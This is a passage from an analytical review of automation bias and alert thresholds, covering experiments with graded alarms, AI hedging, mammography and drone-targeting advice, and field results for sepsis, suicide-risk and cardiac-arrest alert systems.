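Graded alarms help in a different way when operators can check whether an alert is correct. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave half of their 60 participants a button that revealed a picture of the container's true state. Without the button, people with a graded alarm made fewer mistakes than people with an on-or-off one. With it, both groups made equally few mistakes, but people with the graded alarm completed more of the ordering task. They checked 92% of the less certain warnings, shown in amber, but only 37% of the red alarms,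 while people with the on-or-off alarm checked 92% of all alerts. The version with the button is closer to the work of radiologists and baggage screeners, who can usually look at the image behind a flag, although a real image is seldom as conclusive as the picture was.

That saving in time did not appear in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, where all three groups ordered chemicals equally well. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms but are more likely to pick the true ones, especially under high workload. Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit from a graded traffic alert among student pilots, who are closer to trained operators than most of these participants. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether that was a fair test, because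 the grades reflected the distance between aircraft rather than the probability that an alert was true.

### Moving the cut-off for a mark

If a program draws a box around every object that scores 50% or higher, an object at 51% looks the same as one at 99%, and an object at 49% looks like empty ground. The operator cannot see the cut-off, and if someone changes it, the same box means something different.

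Users of the three-grade alarm behaved as if it had only one cut-off, between yellow and amber. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, therefore compared the graded alarms with two on-or-off alarms in the same chemical plant. The loose alarm gave an alert at any sign of a fault and was right 43% of the time. The strict alarm used the yellow-amber boundary as its only cut-off and was right 69% of the time. Sixty students took part, and again they could not inspect the containers.

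The strict alarm produced the best results of the four systems, and significantly fewer missed faults than any other. By itself it misses more faults than the loose alarm, but people acted on nearly every alarm it gave. Most users of the loose alarm responded to only some of its alarms, and so missed faults that it had detected. Unnecessary repairs did not differ significantly between the systems. The three-grade alarm came second, and its users separated faulty containers from sound ones significantly better than users of the loose alarm did.

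This result is easy to over-apply. With the proportions in the table above, the loose alarm misses 1 of the 30 faulty containers and the strict one misses 7. Few hospitals would accept a program that missed almost a quarter of cancers. The green light looks the same under both settings, but about 3% of unflagged containers are faulty under the loose setting and 11% under the strict one. For an operator who acts on every alarm, the loose setting is better if a miss is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary repair. The students lost the same two points for either mistake, so they had no reason to act on every alarm.

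The pilots studied by Wickens and Colcombe did better with the looser of two cut-offs, the opposite of the Berlin result. This may be because most of their alerts were correct even at the looser setting, so they had less reason to ignore them. Their traffic display may also have helped, because they could use it to look for conflicts themselves, while the students had only the light. A strict cut-off is safest when operators would ignore a looser one, but it is most dangerous when they need the mark to find the case at all.

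### Hedging in words

Systems that communicate in sentences can hedge, for example by adding that they are not sure. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with recordings of a game in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI tried to identify it among 24 confusingly similar pieces. The AI was GPT-4.1, which was several generations old by the time of the study, and it chose correctly in only 36% of the recorded attempts.

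The researchers showed these recorded moves to 210 British adults, who took the describing player's position and decided whether to accept each move. Everyone saw the same moves, but each person saw only one of five versions of the display.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
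| The same, with hedges added only to wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges added when the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People could not use the original messages to tell right moves from wrong ones. Describing the chosen piece helped considerably, even though it made the AI sound no less confident, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Karen Feigh presented a study with a similar result at the National Academies workshop, in which giving people a better view of the information behind an automated suggestion improved their performance and helped them notice its mistakes, but lowered their trust in it.

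People did better still when they saw well-placed hedges, and about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers placed these hedges themselves, on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

In the realistic version, the AI gave a probability for each piece, and the message included a hedge whenever those probabilities were spread out beyond a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off so that hedges would appear about as often as the AI made mistakes. Of the 42 moves that received a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, a hedge carried almost no information. People still accepted only 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. They may also have read the absence of a hedge as reassurance, since acceptance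 of wrong moves without one rose from 56% to 62%, but the researchers did not test that small change for significance.

Poelitz and colleagues warn that hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. The comparison with plain descriptions supports that only weakly, because none of the differences in how well people judged the moves was statistically significant. Stronger evidence against this particular hedge comes from separate tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The spread of the probabilities, on which the hedge was based, separated wrong choices from right ones only slightly better than chance, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.55 to 0.66.

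When the researchers filled the board with pieces that resembled the right one, all three models made many more mistakes, but their stated uncertainty hardly rose. The signal was therefore weakest when an operator would most need it. The models often moved their confidence from the right piece to a wrong one instead of dividing it among the look-alikes. If a target-recognition system behaved this way when a civilian lorry resembled a military one, neither a hedge nor a list of possible answers would reliably warn the operator.

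## Experiments on following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

To measure automation bias, researchers plant errors in a system's advice and count how often people follow the wrong advice. To measure how much harm that advice does, they also need to know how well people do on the same cases with no advice, which several well-known experiments did not test. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time when a program is right and 20% when it is wrong. The 60-point gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and researchers can't separate the two without the no-advice results.

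### Students and pilots in flight simulators

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment that became a model for later ones, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students each fly eight simulated flights. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response, and the other half had no aid. The aided students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map did not.

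Skitka's report to NASA gives the fullest results. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. The other group received no instructions, so there is no unaided rate to compare with the 65%.

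In the 1999 paper, the unaided students did better only on the events the aid had missed, a qualification missing from the abstract. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84, so the aid's correct announcements helped more than its errors harmed. This comparison counts every event equally, however, and an aid that helps with routine events but fails to announce an occasional emergency could still lead to deaths.

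Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. In a separate experiment, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember confirming signs that had not been present, so a pilot's account of such a decision may be unreliable.

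### Radiologists given the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the published rates to those 40 mammograms.

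| Radiologist's experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy, and only the most experienced group did better. The less experienced groups rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and misjudged most of the mammograms that came with wrong ones.

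The published abstract gives no unaided readings, so the gap between the two middle columns does not measure harm. The 11 least experienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, and might have misjudged many of the 12 difficult mammograms even unaided.

A more recent experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, used a real program and shifted 30% of its categories by one step. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with the program, and with the program plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. When they saw a wrong category before deciding, they followed it 36% of the time. When they saw it after reaching their own view, it led them to revise that view wrongly 34% of the time. With heatmaps, both rates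 fell to about 17%. But the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice before they saw the heatmaps, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial program rather than invented ones. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the program and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the program had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. This is the clearest measurement of harm to experienced doctors' accuracy, since the same people read the same images both times. The study's weakness is that every reader worked without the program first, so the fall could reflect some other change in the readers between the rounds.

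The same readers did better with the program on the 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. The program marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been too suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's images with marks of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read alone, but only two did with the program.

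Advice can also change what a doctor does without changing the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology residents wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, the residents still changed the patient's management to match the AI. An experiment that recorded only the diagnosis would have counted those cases as successes.

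### Decisions about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people on a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall the mark. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the advice was random, and they never learned which answers were right.

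When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time and reversed the implied decision about firing 62% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72% of rounds, but after a disagreement their final answers were right in 54%. Accuracy would have fallen to about 46% if they had switched regardless of whether they were right, so they could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. A second experiment, with on-screen robots, also found that people deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

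People had some reason to defer. They rated their confidence in their first answers at an average of 55 out of 100, and the robot had told them that it was programmed to process images but could make mistakes. Their one clue that it might be guessing was that it disagreed with them half the time. Two judges who make independent errors on a question with two answers disagree that often only if at least one of them is guessing. Few people would notice this over 12 rounds. The experiment shows how readily people defer to an unfamiliar system when they doubt themselves. It is much weaker evidence about trained analysts, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it as a model of military target identification.

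Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human advisor. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The advisor recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets moved towards that choice, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human. When the advisor then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 moved again.

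The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets' changes of mind do not count as automation bias. Some cadets might also have changed their answers on a second look without any advice, and there was no control group without advice to test this. The figures for the robot and the human were nearly equal, which suggests that the cadets were responding to advice in general and did not defer more to a machine.

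A much larger experiment, by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft and recorded how often they switched their answers after a recommendation. According to Romeo and Conti, people who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable relied on it about as much as they should. Romeo and Conti attribute the middle group's behaviour to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. But Horowitz and Kahn could not assign knowledge at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as education.

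### Good advice ignored

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to work through written cases, either with conventional resources alone or with a large language model as well. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources, so the physicians with access missed most of the available improvement.

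Some of that gap may reflect unfamiliarity with the tool, since the physicians had to write their own questions for the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reviews later trials and finds more benefit where doctors had training in AI or worked with the model in a structured way. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists also gained little from AI on average, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight, even though they needed no skill to obtain them.

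There are signs of the same reluctance outside the laboratory. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, a program read mammograms alongside two radiologists. DOTmed, a medical trade site, reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of women whom only the program had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, although the program identified cancer at a higher rate. Recalling fewer women was a mistake only if the program's flags deserved more weight than the radiologist's, which the higher detection rate suggests but does not prove.

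Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), measured how clinicians followed wrong advice and ignored right advice in four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. One of their indexes compares the odds that a clinician keeps a wrong answer despite right advice with the odds that the clinician switches to the right one. It was 6.94 for MRI scans, so clinicians given right advice after a wrong answer kept their answer much more often than they switched. Overall, advice influenced decisions about X-rays the most.

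Published reviews can make people seem to ignore good advice less often than they do. Romeo and Conti included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, and most of those measured whether people agreed with wrong advice. Their review is useful for testing explanations of automation bias, but it cannot show whether people more often follow wrong advice or ignore good advice.

### How one group makes both mistakes

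Suppose an operator cannot tell right advice from wrong and follows 70% of the system's advice. That operator rejects 30% of the right advice (automation neglect) and accepts 70% of the wrong advice (automation bias). Following more advice reduces the neglect but worsens the bias. The operator can reduce both only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 48.5%, lower than the 60% they would have scored by always copying the AI.

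Another group also saw the AI's written explanation. They agreed with 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which raised their accuracy to 72.5%. They both followed wrong advice and ignored good advice less often, which is consistent with the explanations helping them judge the answers. On visual pattern puzzles, explanations brought no significant gain over the AI's answer alone, perhaps because a verbal argument is harder to check against a grid of shapes.

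The puzzle experiment also needed its unaided group, because without it the results would look like heavy automation bias. People with AI help solved between 16% and 38% of the puzzles that the AI had got wrong, but people without help solved only 24.6% of the puzzles overall. The AI's wrong answers probably lowered people's scores only slightly, because they would have failed most of those puzzles anyway.

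People tend to reject advice when they feel sure of themselves, unlike the imaginary operator, who follows it at random. In the drone experiment, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This habit is sensible when confidence tracks accuracy. When it does not, the same person rejects good advice when wrongly certain and accepts bad advice when right but hesitant.

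### Why people follow wrong advice

Romeo and Conti conclude from 35 experiments with 19,774 participants that trust and task complexity are the main causes of automation bias. The evidence for trust is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In a study they review of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how far doctors relied on advice. People's opinions of a system can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Skitka's students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. The radiologists in *Do as AI say* rated AI advice lower but still relied on it.

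*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents gave several reasons for changing a mammogram's category after seeing an AI's output. They cited trust in the AI about as often as they said the output had shown them something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

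The explanation that people rely on aids to save effort has somewhat better support. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events that it didn't announce (correlation 0.44) and followed more of its wrong instructions (0.66). But they were asked about this afterwards and may have been describing what they had already done. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as individuals did, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. In a hiring experiment covered by Romeo and Conti's review, people who checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

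Eye-tracking showed that Taib's readers searched images slightly less when the program marked nothing. Their rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, or about 6%. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that they missed cancers because they searched less, but the drop seems too small to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at the cancers and judged them harmless because the program had not marked them.

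Effort cannot fully explain why people follow wrong advice, because their errors can persist after the advice stops. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers removed it. The errors did not fade over later trials and spread to ambiguous images, so the participants had apparently learned a wrong rule from the AI.

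The evidence on time pressure is thin. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 40 people looked at a problem alone and then saw an AI's suggestion. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and they trusted their own judgment more when they had longer to look at the problem beforehand. But on spatial puzzles, people resisted the AI even when hurried. A missile crew has far less time and much more at stake, so applying these results to one is speculation, though reasonable.

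Inexperience is the best-supported of the four explanations, but mainly for why readers accept false alarms. In Dratsch's experiment, novices were much more likely than experts to accept a category that was too high, but readers at every level were about equally prone to miss disease when the suggested category was too low. Taib's readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, still lost 32 points on cancers that the program had missed. Experience seems to help doctors dismiss a false alarm, perhaps because they can examine the marked spot and recognise it as harmless. It helps less when the program misses disease and marks nothing for them to examine.

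Wrong advice, even when explicit, can sharply reduce specialists' accuracy. In Bond and colleagues' experiment on heart tracings, also included in Romeo and Conti's review, incorrect automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among other doctors.

Three studies in the review found no automation bias. In one, 124 Dutch police officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgment and disregard those that did not. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Romeo and Conti object that confirmation bias cannot explain why people follow advice they say they distrust. Both tendencies probably exist, and which is stronger may depend on whether people have formed a firm view before they receive the advice. The police officers were judging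 familiar kinds of incidents, whereas Holbrook's participants were trying to recall a symbol they had seen for less than a second.

### Planted errors and real errors

The share of wrong advice was 12% in Skitka's experiment, 30% in both experiments with altered mammogram categories, 40% in Cohen's, 47% in Taib's and about half in the drone simulation. Pesapane's team acknowledges that 30% is far above the error rate of a program in clinical use.

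Whether the experiments planted errors at too high a rate depends on which outputs one counts. The classifier in the 10,000-case example is wrong in only 5% of all cases, but about 85% of its flags are false. Operators who look for rare dangers may therefore encounter false flags more often than participants in any of these experiments did, and missed dangers far less often.

Error rates matter most when someone uses an experiment to judge whether a system does more good than harm. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025) gives figures that can be used to calculate this, because participants interpreted each X-ray before and after seeing the AI's output. Correct output raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong output lowered it by 4.8. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. The table shows the average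 change in accuracy for different shares of wrong output, assuming that the effects of correct and wrong output stay the same as the share changes.

| Share of AI output that is wrong | All participants | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +4.3 points | +1.7 points |
| 30% | +7.9 points | +6.2 points |
| 5% | +12.5 points | +11.9 points |

The AI helps on average in every row, even though its wrong output does harm. These averages weight all mistakes equally, and the students' accuracy on X-rays showing disease fell by 3.4 points after they saw the AI's output. A hospital that cares most about missed disease might reject the tool for students despite the better average.

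A similar calculation applies to Taib's result. The program missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, or 35%. At that rate, if readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers the program misses, it must raise their sensitivity on the remaining cancers by about 17 points to offset that loss. If it misses only 10%, a gain of about 3.6 points is enough.

Both calculations assume that an error does no more harm when errors are rare than when they are frequent. That may be wrong, because people grow complacent about a system that is usually right. Participants who notice several mistakes in an hour have reason to stay alert, so a high rate of planted errors could make people look more careful than they would be at work. Comparing the experiments doesn't show how strong this effect is, because they differ in too many other ways.

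Radiologists benefit from AI in some tests without planted errors. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms and detected cancer more accurately with a program's help than without it. But half of the women had cancer, so the readers had good reason to search each image carefully. Taib's readers saw a cancer that the program had missed in about one of every four mammograms. An operator using the classifier in the 10,000-case example would see a missed case about once in every 1,000, after a long run of cases in which it had been right to trust the system when it flagged nothing.

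## Hospitals, screening and emergency calls: records and trials of systems in use

Records from hospitals and emergency call centres show how often alerts are right and how staff respond to them. Few organisations randomise who gets an alert, so it is often unclear whether the alerts helped anyone.

### A sepsis score with a movable cut-off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is hard to recognise early, when treatment works best. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by the American medical-records company Epic Systems, repeatedly gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

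A study published in 2021 tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, with alerts set at a score of 6 or higher. That threshold was within the range Epic recommended, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis, and doctors had already given 17 of them timely antibiotics. Only one flag in 38 identified a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

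Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses, but the model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, so no threshold could have worked well.

The same cut-off produced different results elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. A cut-off of 6 flagged 4.9% of visits there, compared with 18% in Michigan, and about 31% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 12% in Michigan. But when the researchers counted only a six-hour window around sepsis, the model caught 14.7% of cases. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with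 several illnesses.

Timing explains part of the model's weakness. In a later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the area under the curve was 0.87 when researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and the researchers think the model was partly detecting that suspicion. An alert may therefore reflect the doctor's own suspicion, even if she reads it as an independent second opinion.

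Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the four systems, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

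| Health system | Area under the curve | Cut-off needed | Patients with sepsis | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the score is not a probability, and Epic recommended 25 as a cut-off for initial testing. In the tuned versions, a cut-off of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% in the other three systems. The table also shows that the model ranked patients best at MetroHealth. An alert there was still less likely to be right than one in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as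 common in Oregon.

The 60% figure excludes patients who had sepsis within the first hour of care but no blood count by then. The researchers left them out because the model is unreliable in that hour without a count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. With them included, the model caught about 42% of cases.

The second version outperformed the first in all four systems, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers used only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. One patient can still trigger many alerts because the model recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

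These results may overstate the model's performance. Patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Because the alerts were live, an alert could prompt the orders that later made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

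### Flagging a fixed share of patients

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sets its suicide-risk threshold by rank instead of by score. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has ranked each facility's patients every month by their predicted risk of suicide and flagged the top 0.1%. A coordinator then asks each flagged patient's clinician to review the patient's care and contact them.

This rule fixes the workload at about 6,300 patients a month nationwide, but it does not fix the level of risk at the cutoff. Each facility ranks only its own patients, so a veteran just below the cutoff at one facility may be at higher risk than a veteran above it at another.

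The VA chose the top 0.1% of patients after finding that they died by suicide at 30 times the average rate. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, applied the original model to records from five months of 2018. The table gives monthly averages.

| Outcome within 30 days | All patients | Flagged patients | Chance for a flagged patient | Share of cases not flagged |
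|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,850 | 98.1% |
| Suicide or attempted suicide | 2,236 | 325 | 1 in 19 | 85.5% |

The list had about 35 times as many people as there were suicides, so even a perfect model would have been right about fewer than 3% of the people on it. The better test is the share of the deaths that the list included, which was about 2%. The second row is more encouraging and probably more useful to a clinician deciding how urgently to call.

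Patients just below the threshold were also at high risk. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, followed flagged patients and those ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. Within six months, about 28 in 10,000 flagged patients died by suicide, compared with 16 in 10,000 in the lower-ranked group. Under the cost formula, calling a patient is justified even when the probability of suicide is very low, because a death is thousands of times worse than an unnecessary call. That would favour flagging many more patients, but only if the calls prevent deaths.

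According to McCarthy's VA slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of flagged patients in March 2017, and staff tried to contact 43%. By September 2021, both figures were 99%.

Measuring the effect on patients was difficult because people often enter the top 0.1% during a crisis and would tend to improve anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore made three comparisons:

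1. They measured how flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after it.
2. They subtracted the change among patients just below the line.
3. They did the same for patients whom the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and subtracted that result too.

After the programme began, flagged patients completed slightly more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were less likely to have a recorded suicide attempt. The share of patients with a recorded attempt fell by 2 percentage points before adjustment for age and sex, and by 5 points after it. Both estimates show a fall, but its size is uncertain because such a simple adjustment more than doubled the estimate.

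The researchers found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found none. They estimated an 8% lower risk of suicide over two years, but the margin of error ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients. The programme could therefore be preventing some deaths that the study was too small to detect. It may also work less well for those most likely to die, because people who die by suicide are more often older and male than those who survive an attempt, and tend to use more lethal methods.

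The VA replaced the model in June 2025. The original gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" and omitted sexual trauma during military service, according to an investigation by the news organisation The Fuller Project, described in *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The new version includes sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and leaves out race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new version uses 650 predictors, up from 61, that its developers built it on records of more than 7 million veterans, and that it identifies cases better than the original. The studies of deaths cover only patients flagged by the original model.

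### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An emergency dispatcher has seconds to act on a flag, compared with the weeks that VA staff had. The dispatcher has to recognise from what the caller says that someone's heart has stopped, then explain how to give chest compressions. In Copenhagen, a program analysed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a preset threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

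Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) reported a randomised trial of these alerts in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Over 16 months the program processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests. At the chosen threshold it recognised a larger share of the cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but a much smaller share of its alarms were correct.

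| | Arrests recognised | Other calls correctly left alone | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 85.0% | 97.4% | 17.8% |
| Dispatchers | 77.5% | 99.6% | 55.8% |

Whenever the program flagged a possible cardiac arrest, its alert was randomly either shown to the dispatcher or withheld. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, although the alert typically appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest.

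Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen, which supports this conclusion, but the trial could show only a small benefit because it included only calls on which the program had raised an alarm, and dispatchers recognised most of those arrests anyway. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 9.5. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

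Dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, because more than four in five alerts were false. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Acting on every alert is therefore better if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily, which most people would probably accept unless ambulances were very scarce.

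The trial could not measure harm from false alerts, because its main analysis excluded calls that turned out not to be cardiac arrests. It also measured dispatchers' recognition of arrests rather than patients' survival. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them, which would make the measured benefit too small. The program was unavailable for about a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small.

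### Patients on either side of a cut-off

When a hospital has not randomised its alerts, comparing flagged with unflagged patients is misleading because flagged patients are sicker and do worse even if the alert helps them. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing patients who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it.

At Stanford Hospital, Epic's Deterioration Index scores patients from 0 to 100 for the risk that they will soon need emergency help or die. In four general wards, a score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. The hospital chose 65 after testing the index on its own patients. At that threshold, about a fifth of alerts were correct, and they caught about a fifth of the deteriorations that followed 6 to 18 hours later.

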